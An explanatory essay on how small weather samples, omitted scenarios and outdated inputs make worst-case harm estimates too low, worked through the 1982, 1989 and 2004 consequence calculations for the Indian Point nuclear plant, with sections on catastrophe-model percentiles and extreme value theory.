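# How small samples and outdated models understate worst-case harm in risk assessment

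## How a worst-case estimate is built

A worst-case estimate is a figure for the greatest harm that an accident, an attack or a technology might cause. Usually the event has never happened, so analysts can't measure the harm. Instead, they list ways things could go wrong and use a model to calculate the harm from each. Regulators have used such estimates since the 1970s to judge the safety of nuclear power plants, and governments and companies now want something similar for advanced AI. These estimates depend heavily on which scenarios analysts include and how old the model's data and formulas are.

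Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson River 35 miles from midtown Manhattan, is a useful example because analysts have calculated its worst case several times. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, included it in *Technical guidance for siting criteria development*, a study meant to help the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, write rules on where they may be built. Lyman (2004) re-examined that work in *Chernobyl on the Hudson?*. Sandia had calculated only 100 of the 8,760 hourly weather sequences in a year, used population data from the 1970 census, and assumed a cancer risk from radiation that was a quarter of the 2004 figure. Lyman wrote for Riverkeeper, a group that had petitioned the NRC to shut the plant, so the conclusions call for some caution, but anyone can check these inputs. With newer inputs and every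 hour of the year calculated, Lyman's highest figure for later cancer deaths was 518,000, against Sandia's 14,000, while the highest figure for quick deaths from radiation sickness was slightly lower than Sandia's.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is that, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a line in a table, with a scenario *s* (one specified course of events), its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole table:

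$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

A line in such a table nearly always stands for a group of related events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every size, each causing slightly different damage. The analyst has to define the groups so that no event falls into two of them.

Many people define risk simply as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. In Lyman's reactor example, a release that would kill 100,000 people through cancer, with a probability of one in 100,000 per year, counts as one death a year. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes the same objection on behalf of decision-makers, who may reasonably give extremes more weight than the average does. Anyone concerned with the worst case therefore has to consider probability and consequence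 separately.

### The consequence chain

The *x* in each line has to come from somewhere. For a reactor accident it comes from a consequence model, a computer program that follows radioactive material from the damaged reactor to the people it harms. In its simplest form the calculation is one multiplication:

**harm = amount released × exposure per person for each unit released × number of people exposed × harm per unit of exposure**

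In an invented example, a release of 100 units gives the average person downwind a dose of 0.0002 sieverts per unit, or 0.02 sieverts in total (the sievert measures radiation dose by its effect on the body). A million people together receive 20,000 sieverts, and at 0.05 cancer deaths per sievert, the release eventually kills 1,000 of them. If the analyst's figure for cancer deaths per sievert is four times too low, the estimated death toll is 250, and it would be four times too low whatever the other three numbers were. Errors in different numbers compound, so if the population count is also 20 percent too low, the estimate falls to 200.

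The source term describes how much material escapes, when, at what height and with how much heat. A hot plume rises, so it carries contamination further but leaves less of it near the plant.

The exposure depends on the weather. The programs behind the Indian Point figures model the plume as moving in a straight line, densest along the middle and thinning to either side on a bell curve, while particles settle out or are washed down by rain. A weather trial is one such calculation, starting at a particular hour of recorded weather, so a year of hourly records allows 8,760 trials. Analysts use past weather because they can't know what the weather will be during a future accident. Clayton, Bixler and Compton (2022), in *HYSPLIT/MACCS Atmospheric Dispersion Model Technical Documentation and Benchmark Analysis*, call this a fundamental assumption of the NRC's current program and advise using recent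 records because weather changes over time.

The number of people comes from a census laid over a map, and the program then adjusts their exposure for evacuation and sheltering indoors. Finally, a dose-response model converts exposure into a probability or amount of harm.

The single multiplication does hide something. People in different places get different doses, so the program really works place by place:

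$$H = \sum_j N_j \, f(Q \, s_j)$$

Here *H* is the total harm, *Q* the amount released, *s*<sub>j</sub> the dose per unit released at place *j*, *N*<sub>j</sub> the number of people there and *f* the dose-response model. If harm rises in a straight line with dose, as in Lyman's calculation of latent cancer fatalities (deaths from cancer years after the exposure), only the total dose matters and the formula reduces to the simple product. Early fatalities, which are deaths from acute radiation sickness soon after a release, occur only above a threshold dose. The same total dose might cause no early deaths if the wind spreads it thinly over a region, but thousands if a rainstorm drops it on one town. This is one reason a few hours of unusual weather in a year can dominate the worst end of the results.

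### Exceedance curve, mean, percentile and peak

The table gives invented figures for later cancer deaths from one fixed release near a coastal city, with the chain run for several kinds of weather. The probabilities apply once the release has happened. Multiplying them by the yearly probability of the release gives yearly risks.

| Weather | Probability | Cancer deaths | Probability of more deaths than this |
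|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wind out to sea | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| Dry, wind over farmland | 30% | 100 | 20% |
| Dry, wind over the suburbs | 15% | 1,000 | 5% |
| Dry, wind over the city | 4% | 5,000 | 1% |
| Rain over the city | 1% | 40,000 | 0% |

The rows run from least to most harmful, and each entry in the last column is the sum of the probabilities of the rows below it. Plotting that column against deaths gives an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that the actual harm exceeds each level. Kaplan and Garrick build their curve almost the same way, but they include the row itself in the sum, so their curve gives the chance of *at least* that much harm. The curve has visible steps when there are only five rows and becomes nearly smooth with thousands of weather trials. The tail is the end of the curve that covers the rare, most harmful outcomes.

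The mean is the sum of each probability times its deaths, or 5 + 30 + 150 + 200 + 400 = 785. More than half of that comes from the row with a 1 percent chance. The 95th percentile is the level that the harm exceeds only 5 percent of the time, here 1,000 deaths. The 99th percentile is 5,000 deaths. The peak is the largest consequence among the cases calculated, here 40,000 deaths.

Suppose the analyst leaves out the rainy row and divides its 1 percent among the other rows in proportion. The mean falls by half, to about 389, and the peak falls to 5,000, an eighth of what it was. The 95th percentile stays at 1,000. A stable 95th percentile is therefore no evidence that the calculation accounts for the outcomes beyond it.

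People choose which of these numbers to quote based on what they want to know. Most reactor risk assessments use annual means, according to Clayton and colleagues. For a terrorist attack, Lyman took the 95th percentile as a reasonable estimate of the likely outcome, arguing that attackers would choose their weather but could not forecast it perfectly.

The peak needs more care than the others because it depends on how many cases the analyst ran. Adding cases can raise it or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. The worst case can also be a different event for each type of harm. In Lyman's calculation, the weather that causes the most early fatalities typically brings heavy fallout close to the plant, while the weather that causes the most cancer deaths brings rain over New York City. Adding the two peaks together would give a total that no single case in the results produced.

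### Chance variability and uncertainty of knowledge

The probabilities in the table describe aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation, like that of the weather on the day, that more knowledge would not remove. The deaths column depends on a figure for the cancer risk of radiation, which has one true value that nobody knows exactly. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from incomplete knowledge, and research can reduce it. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a one in six chance and only the throw is uncertain. If someone may have loaded it, the chances are uncertain too.

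Analysts who keep the two apart end up with more than one curve. Suppose an analyst thinks the true cancer risk is equally likely to be the figure used for the table or four times that figure. The higher figure quadruples every entry in the deaths column and extends the exceedance curve to 160,000 deaths. The chance of more than 40,000 deaths is zero on the original curve, but half a percent when averaged over both curves. An analyst who used only the lower figure would have missed the worst part of the tail, even with every hour of weather included.

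Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted a family of curves, each labelled with a degree of confidence. The 90 percent curve, for example, gives a frequency for each level of damage, and one can be 90 percent confident that the true frequency is no higher.

### Three places where the tail can go missing

A risk estimate can miss the worst outcomes before any calculation starts, because the scenarios that lead to them were left off the list. According to Sandia National Laboratories' foreword to the 1982 study, the NRC staff drew up a set of releases meant to cover the full range of severe accidents at typical reactors. Lyman points out that the study covered only operating reactors and left out the pools where plants store their used fuel. Lyman's own calculation leaves them out too. A scenario may be missing because nobody thought of it or because analysts screened it out, meaning they dropped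 it on purpose, usually because they judged it too improbable. Either way, no statistic computed from the remaining scenarios can reveal the omission. Paté-Cornell considers ignoring a rare but grave event a serious decision that analysts should at least make explicitly.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American assessment of 1975, had objected to the whole method because the list of possible accidents is endless and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick answered that one can add a final row called "other" and estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet in all the years of operation. This answer is better than it looks, but it supplies only the probability. Years without an event put a limit on how often it occurs, but they provide almost no information about how many people it would kill, which is the number needed to estimate the tail.

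Sampling can also leave the worst outcomes out of an estimate. The analyst may have the right scenario and the weather data, but run only some of the hours and miss the harmful ones. Lyman compared a sample of about 100 weather sequences with the full year and found the peak at least 30 percent lower in the sample. Analysts probably began sampling to save computing time, and Lyman saw no need for it on the computers of 2004. They still sample, as they now often repeat the whole calculation hundreds or thousands of times to test other inputs. Clayton and colleagues give about 1,000 of the 8,760 trials as current practice.

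An estimate can also be wrong when the list is complete and the analyst runs every hour, if the functions or data are out of date. An estimate's model vintage is the date of the data, functions and code behind it. An old cancer coefficient leaves every row in the table but shrinks the whole deaths column by the same factor. The curve keeps its shape and looks normal, and running more weather trials only reproduces the error with greater precision.

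In its 2017 guidance on uncertainty, the NRC divides uncertainty of knowledge into completeness, parameter and model uncertainty. It explicitly treats accident sequences left out of a model as uncertainty of knowledge, not chance. Omitted scenarios fall under completeness, and old data and old functions fall under parameter and model uncertainty. Unsampled weather does not fit well in any of the three, because the records exist and the analyst could have used them. It is the easiest of these failures to fix, because it requires only more computing.

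An old estimate is not always too low. In 1989, Jow, Sprung and colleagues, in *Reactor Accident Consequence Analysis Code (MACCS)*, ran Sandia's older program, CRAC2, and its successor, MACCS, with the population around Indian Point, New York City weather, and identical assumptions about the release and the evacuation. Estimated latent cancer fatalities rose from 7,490 with CRAC2 to about 9,900 with MACCS, while early fatalities fell from 436 to 238 or 197, depending on the medical care assumed. They could not tell which of the many changes was responsible, and thought the differences were probably too small to matter compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

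Lyman's update also includes corrections that lower the projected death count. Newer factors for converting inhaled and swallowed radioactive material into dose cut the projected cancer deaths from a severe accident by about a third. Lyman had earlier found an error that made the successor program overcount cancer deaths from very large releases, which inflates the worst-case end of the estimates, and Sandia corrected it. Each step of an old model is worth rechecking, but no one can tell from the model's age whether the corrections will raise or lower the estimate.

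## One reactor calculated three times: Indian Point

Sandia's analysts wanted to advise the NRC on where future reactors could go, not to find the worst accident at Indian Point. They placed the same imaginary 1,120-megawatt reactor at each of 91 American sites, assumed that it melted down, and compared the harm. To test how much a faster evacuation or a hotter plume mattered, they changed only that input in their base case, Indian Point.

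### The peaks of 1982

The base case in *Technical guidance for siting criteria development* assumes a very large release near the ground, with no heat to lift it. The release starts an hour and a half into the accident and contains 45 percent of the core's iodine and 67 percent of its caesium. Everyone within 10 miles is assumed to drive away at 10 miles an hour after a delay of one, three or five hours. Sandia modelled this with its program CRAC2, which sorted a year of New York City weather records and drew about 100 weather sequences from them. The published report gives the average results.

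The peaks stayed in the raw computer output, which Sandia had given the NRC on microfiche the year before. According to Lyman, Congressman Edward Markey obtained them and passed them to the Washington Post, which ran the story on 1 November 1982. Greenpeace's *Appendix B* (2024) reproduces the table that went to Congress, with the results scaled to the power of each real reactor. The peaks for Indian Point's unit 3 are 50,000 early fatalities and 14,000 cancer deaths, and those for the slightly smaller unit 2 are 46,000 and 13,000.

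NRC staff briefed their commissioners nine days after the story, and the briefing papers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982), show how they arrived at a probability of one in a billion per year for the peak. They multiplied four numbers:

- 1 in 10,000 per year that the core melts
- 1 in 10 that a melted core leads to the large release
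- 1 in 10 that such a release kills anyone quickly
- 1 in 1,000 that the weather and the wind then combine into the worst case

The staff also pointed out that estimates this large were not new. In December 1980 the NRC's chairman had sent a Senate committee a range of 700 to 50,000 early fatalities for events with the same one-in-a-billion probability.

Sandia National Laboratories sent its own reply to the NRC's chairman two days after the briefing, in a letter titled *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982). It wrote that the peaks had "no practical significance" and that it had left them out of its report for this reason. It also thought the assumed release might be too large by a factor of ten or more. Early fatalities occur only above a threshold dose, so a release a tenth the size would cut their average number by a factor of a hundred or more.

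Together, the last two of the staff's four numbers give a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst weather once the large release has happened. That is about one hour in fourteen months. A program that used 100 weather sequences, even with each one pointed in several directions, had very little data from which to estimate such a chance. These peaks can lie far above the average. On one page of raw output in the briefing papers, for a planned plant at Allens Creek, the average is 31 early fatalities and the peak is 7,410, about 240 times as many.

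### The same problem on a newer program, 1989

In the comparison from the previous section, Jow and colleagues ran the old Indian Point problem on CRAC2 and its successor, MACCS, changing only the programs and the values supplied with them. Mean early fatalities fell from 436 to 238 or 197, and mean latent cancer fatalities rose from 7,490 to about 9,900.

The fall in early fatalities is surprising because people die at lower doses in MACCS than in CRAC2. In CRAC2, the dose that kills half the people exposed is 5.1 sieverts, assuming that all of them get good hospital care. In MACCS, it is 4.5 sieverts with the same care, and 3.8 if half the victims get only minimal care. This change alone should have raised the count, so something else must have more than offset it.

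One possible explanation is the shape of the plume. CRAC2 treated the plume's cross-section as a flat strip, with the same concentration everywhere inside and none outside. MACCS used a series of steps that follow the bell curve more closely, so people towards the edge get smaller doses, some of which may fall below the lethal range. Jow and colleagues did not test this or any other single change. They listed the intermediate results that someone would have to compare, such as the spread of the plume, fallout and individual doses, but did not compare them.

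They also reported no peaks. Their comparison is good evidence that changing the program moved the average number of cancers by only about a third, but it doesn't show how the change affected the tail.

### Every hour of the year, 2004

Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, made the third calculation, which Riverkeeper commissioned and published. Neither group was neutral. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned the NRC to suspend operations at Indian Point after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Riverkeeper (2012) says it requested an emergency shutdown on 8 November 2001.

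Lyman used MACCS2, the 1997 version of Sandia's program, to model a large release from unit 2. The program simulated the release starting at each of the 8,760 hours in the weather file, with the plume pointed in each of 16 compass directions, for a total of 140,160 cases. It weighted each direction by how often the wind at Indian Point blows that way. The results below assume that everyone in the ten-mile zone evacuates, and they count only harm from radiation received in the first week. The two rows of deaths cover people within 50 miles.

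| | Mean | 95th percentile | 99.5th percentile | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fatalities | 696 | 3,460 | 16,600 | 43,700 |
| Latent cancer fatalities | 28,100 | 99,400 | 208,000 | 518,000 |
| Greatest distance of an early fatality (miles) | 5.3 | 18 | 24 | 60 |

The peak for cancer is 18 times the mean and two and a half times the 99.5th percentile. A gap that large can mean that a single hour of freak weather produced the peak. Lyman examined the weather behind the peak and concluded that it was not very unusual for New York and looked rare only because of the particular weather file used. A run with weather from the Surry plant in Virginia changed the peak for early fatalities by less than 1 percent and the peak for cancer by less than 5 percent. This is a useful check, but two years of weather from two places is still a small sample.

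The weather file probably doesn't explain any of the difference between the three calculations. Lyman could not get weather records from Indian Point and used the New York City file that came with CRAC2. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's description of the program package, *CRAC2*, lists New York City weather and Indian Point site data among the package's contents. Both earlier calculations also used New York City weather. All three very likely used the same year of records.

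Much else changed besides the number of hours:

| Input | Sandia, 1982 | Lyman, 2004 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | About 100 sequences | All 8,760 hours | Raises the peaks, or leaves them as they were |
| Population | 1970 census | 2000 census, with 2003 estimates near the plant | Raises both kinds of death |
| Cancer deaths per unit of dose | A quarter of the newer figure | Newer figure | Raises cancer deaths fourfold |
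| Time to evacuate the ten-mile zone | Six hours at most | 9 hours 25 minutes | Raises early fatalities |
| Dose that kills half of those exposed | 5.1 sieverts | 3.8 sieverts | Raises early fatalities |
| Share of the core's iodine and caesium released | 45% and 67% | 67% and 67% | Raises doses somewhat |
| Heat in the plume | None | Some | Lowers doses near the plant, carries more material further |
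| Dose from each unit inhaled or swallowed | Older factors | Factors of 1996 | Lowers cancer deaths by about a third |
| Counting error in MACCS2 | Not applicable | Corrected | Lowers cancer deaths from very large releases |

Both corrections in the last two rows lowered the 2004 figures, so an analyst who wanted only the biggest possible number would have had no reason to report them. They are not measured steps from the 1982 result to the 2004 one, however. Lyman measured the drop of about a third against the standard file supplied with MACCS2, not against CRAC2. The counting error was also in MACCS2, and Lyman did not say how much correcting it changed the results.

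Lyman left out the last eight hours of the release, as well as visitors and commuters, who would have added about a quarter to the population of the ten-mile zone. Both omissions lower the estimated harm. The model also assumes that people beyond ten miles do nothing to protect themselves for a week, which raises it. Lyman conceded that this might not be realistic, but argued that no one had prepared these people for an emergency. The assumption could affect the results considerably, because the plant's worst cancer outcomes occur in New York City, which is 24 miles away at its nearest point.

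### Why the cancer peak rose 37-fold

People usually compare Lyman's figure of 518,000 for unit 2 with Sandia's 14,000 for unit 3. Mixing the two reactors appears to be a mistake, but it matters little because they are nearly the same size. The 1982 table lists unit 3 at 965 megawatts, and by 2004 unit 2 ran at 971.

The ratio between them is 37. The newer cancer risk supplies a factor of 4. If sampling made the 1982 peak 30 percent too low, the shortfall Lyman found, running every hour would raise it by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Together that makes

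$$4 \times \frac{1}{0.7} \approx 5.7$$

and a factor of about 6.5 remains to be explained.

Even the 1.43 is borrowed. Lyman's summary gives the 30 percent without conditions, but the section on methods adds that it holds when the program does not rotate the plume into the 16 directions. The final 2004 run did rotate it, and Sandia, which also combined its weather sequences with a separate record of wind directions at the site, probably did something similar in 1982. Rotation sends every sampled sequence over the city at some point, so a sample has fewer ways to miss the worst case. It can still miss the hours when the rain starts at just the wrong time. The true shortfall in 1982 could have been smaller than 30 percent or much larger. (Lyman also measured it with the MACCS2 sampling method and only presumed that CRAC2's behaved the same way.)

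Mean cancer deaths rose from 7,490 in Sandia's CRAC2 calculation to 28,100 in Lyman's, a factor of 3.75, which is about what the newer cancer risk would produce by itself. A change that multiplies every case by the same amount raises the mean and the peak by the same factor. The peak rose ten times as much as the mean, so most of the unexplained part must come from something that acts mainly on the worst cases. General population growth is therefore an unlikely explanation, although growth concentrated under the worst plumes would fit better.

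Another hint in the 1982 table is that Indian Point's peak of 14,000 cancer deaths is lower than the peak at about twenty other plants. Salem, in southern New Jersey, has a peak of 40,000. Vermont Yankee, a reactor about half as powerful as Indian Point's and near the small town of Brattleboro, has 17,000. Sandia had found that peak results depend on the size and distance of nearby population centres, and Indian Point is near New York, the largest in the country. All these figures came from the same program and cancer model, so an outdated cancer risk can't explain why Indian Point ranks so low.

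The most likely explanation is that none of the hundred or so weather sequences drawn for Indian Point had heavy rain falling just as the plume reached New York City, the kind of weather that produced Lyman's peak. That would also explain why Sandia's peak was only about twice its mean. But this is an inference from a table of results, and there are other possible explanations. Lyman's warmer plume would have carried more material as far as the city, and the week without protection may have added deaths there that Sandia's assumptions avoided. CRAC2 could also include cancers from long-term exposure, which Lyman's figure leaves out, but that would make Sandia's number larger and the gap harder to explain.

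How much each of these contributed is unknown. Sandia did not publish the weather sequences behind its peaks, and Lyman withheld the one behind the 2004 peak. Sandia varied single inputs around its own base case, but Lyman did not publish runs that replaced Sandia's inputs with the new ones one at a time. Running CRAC2 on all 8,760 hours with the 1982 inputs would probably answer most of this question and would be easy on a modern computer.

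### The early-fatality peak

The peak estimate of early fatalities fell 13 percent, from 50,000 to 43,700. From this number alone, a reader might conclude that the 1982 calculation was still roughly accurate.

The rest of the results make that hard to believe. Early fatalities occurred as far as 60 miles from the plant, up from 17.5. Mean early fatalities rose from 436 with CRAC2 to 696, about three times what Jow and colleagues got from MACCS. Most of the changes in the table above should have raised the peak, since Lyman used a larger population near the plant, a slower evacuation and a lower lethal dose. The warmer plume lowered the peak and, judging by the 1989 comparison, so did the new program. These large opposing effects seem to have nearly cancelled, but they might not at another plant or for another release.

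Lyman's runs with other emergency responses show how much one input can change this peak. It was 38,700 when everyone in the ten-mile zone stayed indoors for a day before leaving, and 71,300 when everyone there carried on as normal. The peak was higher with evacuation than with staying indoors. Lyman thought this might be because, in rare cases, people travel under the plume at the same speed as it moves. The cancer peak barely changed, staying between 512,000 and 518,000, because most of the people counted in it live outside the zone.

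### The dispute over the 1982 study

After the attacks of September 2001, Riverkeeper and others began citing the 1982 peaks again, and the NRC rejected them in stronger terms than before. In July 2002 an NRC regional administrator wrote to the New York City Council that more realistic, current inputs and methods "would be expected to result in much smaller health consequences". When the agency denied Riverkeeper's petition that November, it added that Sandia had assumed the worst condition for every parameter and no protective action for the first 24 hours.

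Lyman's report, which quotes both documents, disputes nearly all of this. Lyman has the stronger argument on evacuation. Sandia's base case assumes that people leave the ten-mile zone after at most five hours, so the NRC's description is wrong unless it meant people living farther out. Sandia also did not choose the worst value for every input. The NRC's own foreword to the 1982 study explains that the calculations treated weather and emergency response probabilistically and took only the release as given. The peak does reflect the worst weather in the sample, because it is by definition the highest result.

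The size of the release is a harder question. In 1982 the NRC expected new research to shrink the assumed releases considerably, perhaps within a year. Lyman replied that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had since proved large releases possible, and that the NRC's revised figures of 1995 were little different from Sandia's. His version of the 1995 figures leaves out most of the late release and still has 67 percent of the core's caesium released, the same as Sandia's. But the 1995 figures describe what gets out of the reactor into the containment, the strong building around it. Lyman assumed that all of this escaped into the open air, citing earlier NRC analyses in which 80 to 98 percent did. The agreement with Sandia is therefore better evidence for how much material leaves the reactor than for how much escapes the containment.

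Lyman and the NRC also disagreed about probability. Lyman argued that the NRC could not call the worst cases highly unlikely while maintaining, as it did in December 2002, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a terrorist attack. Two of the four numbers behind the one-in-a-billion figure describe equipment failing by chance, so they don't apply if someone causes the failure on purpose. In 1983, a panel of three of the NRC's own administrative judges had made a milder version of this argument. With one judge dissenting, the panel advised the NRC not to set aside severe accidents at Indian Point by always multiplying their consequences by a low probability.

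By late 2003 the NRC was saying that newer analyses had found relatively small health effects from attacks at most sites, but it considered them too sensitive to release. Lyman had published his inputs, and his strongest complaint was that nobody could check the NRC's claim.

Both sides could be right, because they updated different parts of the calculation. Lyman kept a large release and updated most of the later steps, and the average number of deaths rose. The NRC expected fewer deaths mainly because it expected a smaller release and a better emergency response. Lyman's figures do not show that such large releases are likely, but expecting a smaller release does not make the 1982 cancer peak correct for a large one. The NRC did eventually publish new consequence calculations, but the first two plants it studied were Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, not Indian Point.

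## What a small sample shows of the tail

Sandia's program sorted its weather records into groups before drawing about 100 sequences from them. Simple random sampling, in which every hour of the year has an equal chance of selection, is easier to analyse and gives a first idea of how much of the tail a sample that small can miss.

### The chance of missing a rare event

If an outcome has probability *p* on each draw, one draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent draws all miss it with probability

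$$(1-p)^N$$

A sample of 100 therefore misses a 1-in-100 outcome 37 percent of the time and a 1-in-1,000 outcome 90 percent of the time.

The same formula puts a limit on what an analyst can conclude from seeing nothing. Suppose that 100 random hours include none with heavy rain over the city. To find how common such weather could still be, set the chance of missing it to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

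$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 100 draws, the limit is 3 percent, or about 260 hours a year. If heavy rain over the city were more common than that, fewer than one in twenty 100-draw samples would contain none of it, so the analyst can rule out higher values with 95 percent confidence but can't rule out lower ones.

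The rule also applies to Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" accidents, the ones that have never happened. The NRC staff's 1982 figure for a core melt was 1 in 10,000 per year. To show from experience alone that the risk is no higher than that, operators would have to run reactors for a combined 30,000 years without a melt.

### A hundred hours out of 8,760

A random sample of 100 hours from a year has a 1.1 percent chance (100/8,760) of including the hour in which a release would do the most harm. It has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the worst 88 hours, the top 1 percent. About one sample in twenty misses all of the worst 257 hours.

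On average, the worst hour in the sample ranks about 87th in the year. Ranked by severity, the 100 sampled hours divide the other 8,660 into 101 gaps, including one above the worst sampled hour and one below the mildest. Each gap contains about 86 hours on average, so an average of about 86 hours are worse than the worst one sampled.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the tail thins out. In many fields it roughly follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a level of harm *x* is proportional to

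$$x^{-a}$$

A small exponent *a* means a heavy tail. The worst hour of the year is about 87 times rarer than the level a typical sample reaches, so its harm is about 87<sup>1/*a*</sup> times as large.

| Exponent *a* | Effect of doubling the harm on the chance of exceeding it | True peak divided by the sample's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halves it | 87 |
| 2 | Cuts it to a quarter | 9 |
| 4 | Cuts it to a sixteenth | 3 |

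For an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, the true peak would be only about twice the sample's.

The highest of a hundred cases drawn at random from Lyman's 2004 results would have about a 60 percent chance of falling between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles. For cancer deaths, that means a peak between 99,400 and 208,000 instead of 518,000. Lyman measured a smaller shortfall, of 30 percent or more, probably in part because the program did not choose its hours purely at random.

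A full year of weather is a sample too. If harm follows a power law with an exponent of 2, the worst hour in 30 years of records should be about five times as harmful as the worst hour in a typical single year.

### Why the average usually comes out too low

The mean of a random sample is unbiased, so if many analysts each drew their own sample, the average of their estimates would be close to the truth. But most of those estimates could still be too low.

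If a release kills a million people in weather that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any hour, and otherwise kills nobody, the true mean is 1,000 deaths. Of analysts who each sample 100 random hours of weather, about 90 percent never see the fatal weather and report a mean of zero. About 9 percent see it once and report 10,000, ten times too high. The few who see it more than once overestimate by even more. These overestimates balance the zeros on average, but an analyst with only one sample will most likely get zero.

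An analyst can't tell from that sample that anything is missing. Analysts usually calculate the margin of error of a mean from the spread of their results, and in this example 90 percent of them would find no spread. The effect is less extreme for most rare, large losses, but a sample that misses them still has a mean that is too low and a margin of error that is too small.

The invented weather table in the first section is a milder case. A sample of 100 would miss the rain over the city 37 percent of the time, and missing it halves the estimated mean.

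### Percentiles in insurers' catastrophe models

Insurers face this problem with floods and hurricanes. They estimate their losses with catastrophe models, which simulate disasters, the damage to insured buildings and the resulting claims. *Quantifying the sources of simulation uncertainty in natural catastrophe models* (Kaczmarska, Jewson and Bellone, 2017) explains that the most demanding part is simulating tens of thousands of versions of the coming year. This can take months, so the developers do it once and store the results. Customers can use fewer of the stored years to save time, but they can't add any.

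Besides the mean, insurers want figures such as the 200-year loss, which is the 99.5th percentile of annual losses. Only about 50 of 10,000 simulated years are worse than that, so a different set of simulated years would give a somewhat different estimate. Unlike the peak, a percentile estimated from a sample can be too high as well as too low.

The actuary Marcus (2023), in *Simulation Uncertainty*, a presentation for the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, gives the standard formula for the size of this error:

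$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \times \text{slope of the percentile curve at } p$$

Here *p* is the percentile written as a fraction, and *N* is the number of simulated years. The slope measures how fast the loss rises from one percentile to the next. It is steep in the tail, where a tiny step in probability can mean a huge step in loss. For a power-law tail, the formula reduces to a relative error of about

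$$\frac{1}{a\sqrt{k}}$$

where *k* is the number of simulated years beyond the percentile. With 50 such years and an exponent of 2, the error is about 7 percent. This makes *k* a better guide than the total number of runs. A sample of 100 has a single case beyond its 99th percentile, and no formula can get much out of that.

Some insurance contracts require far more simulated years. A reinsurer may agree to pay only if a catastrophe costs more than some high amount, so in most simulated years it pays nothing. Marcus found that high percentiles for contracts like these varied a lot from one run of the model to the next. Estimating them often takes more than 2 million simulated years if the insured properties are not spread over several regions or types of disaster. Marcus thought it would take at least 10 million for nearly all of these percentiles to stabilize. The mean takes far fewer. For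 a loss whose standard deviation is two and a half times its mean, a million simulated years give the mean to within about a quarter of a percent.

The margin of error is itself uncertain, because analysts estimate the slope from the simulated years near the percentile. If they use 30 years, the margin typically changes by around 20 percent in a new run. Marcus recommends using more than 100. He also warns that none of this work tests whether the model is any good.

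### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

When a sample has too few extreme cases, analysts can fit a curve to the ones it has and extend it to rarer events. Extreme value theory tells them what kind of curve to use. For a wide class of distributions, once a threshold *u* is high enough, the chance of exceeding it by more than *w* is approximately

$$P(X > u + w \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

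The generalized Pareto distribution describes how far outcomes exceed a chosen threshold. The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent *a* = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, outcomes have an upper limit. The analyst picks the threshold and estimates σ and ξ using only the cases above it.

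The basic form of the method assumes that the cases are independent and come from one distribution that does not change over time. It also assumes that the threshold is high enough, which is hard to check. If the threshold is too low, it includes milder events, which may have different causes from the worst ones and so distort the curve, but raising it leaves fewer cases to work with.

Small errors in ξ cause large errors in estimates of harm far out in the tail. Suppose an analyst keeps the 10 worst of 100 sampled hours and wants to estimate the harm in the worst hour of the year, which is 876 times rarer than an hour above the threshold. If the best estimate of ξ is zero, the estimated harm is 6.8σ above the threshold. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√*n* for *n* cases, or 0.32 here. Lowering ξ by one standard error reduces the estimate to 2.8σ, and raising it by one increases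 the estimate to 24σ. An estimate with that much uncertainty is close to useless, although it is less misleading than reporting the sample's peak as the worst case.

A curve that fits the data well can also fail further out. Between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles of Lyman's results, early fatalities rise almost fivefold while the chance of exceeding them falls tenfold. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 1.5. Extended to the worst hour of the year, it predicts more than 200,000 early fatalities, about five times the peak that Lyman calculated, probably because only a limited number of people live close enough to receive a lethal dose. Extreme value theory does not account for where people live, so the analyst has to notice such limits.

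### The mean hidden in the unseen tail

If ξ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean. A sample still has a finite mean, but it tends to keep growing as more data come in. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimated ξ at about 1.6 for 565 armed conflicts since the year 1, with deaths scaled to today's world population. The true mean must still be finite, because a war can't kill more people than exist.

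To include that limit, they stretched the scale on which they measured deaths:

$$z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

Here *y* is the number of deaths in a war, *L* is the smallest death toll included and *H* is the world population. For nearly all the wars in the data, *z* is almost the same as *y*, but as *y* approaches *H*, *z* goes to infinity. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to *z*, converted the fitted curve back into deaths, and calculated its mean. They call this the shadow mean, because it includes wars larger than any that have happened.

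For wars with more than 145,000 deaths on the rescaled measure, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. Other thresholds gave ratios from 1.85 to 2.88. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the ratio at three or more.

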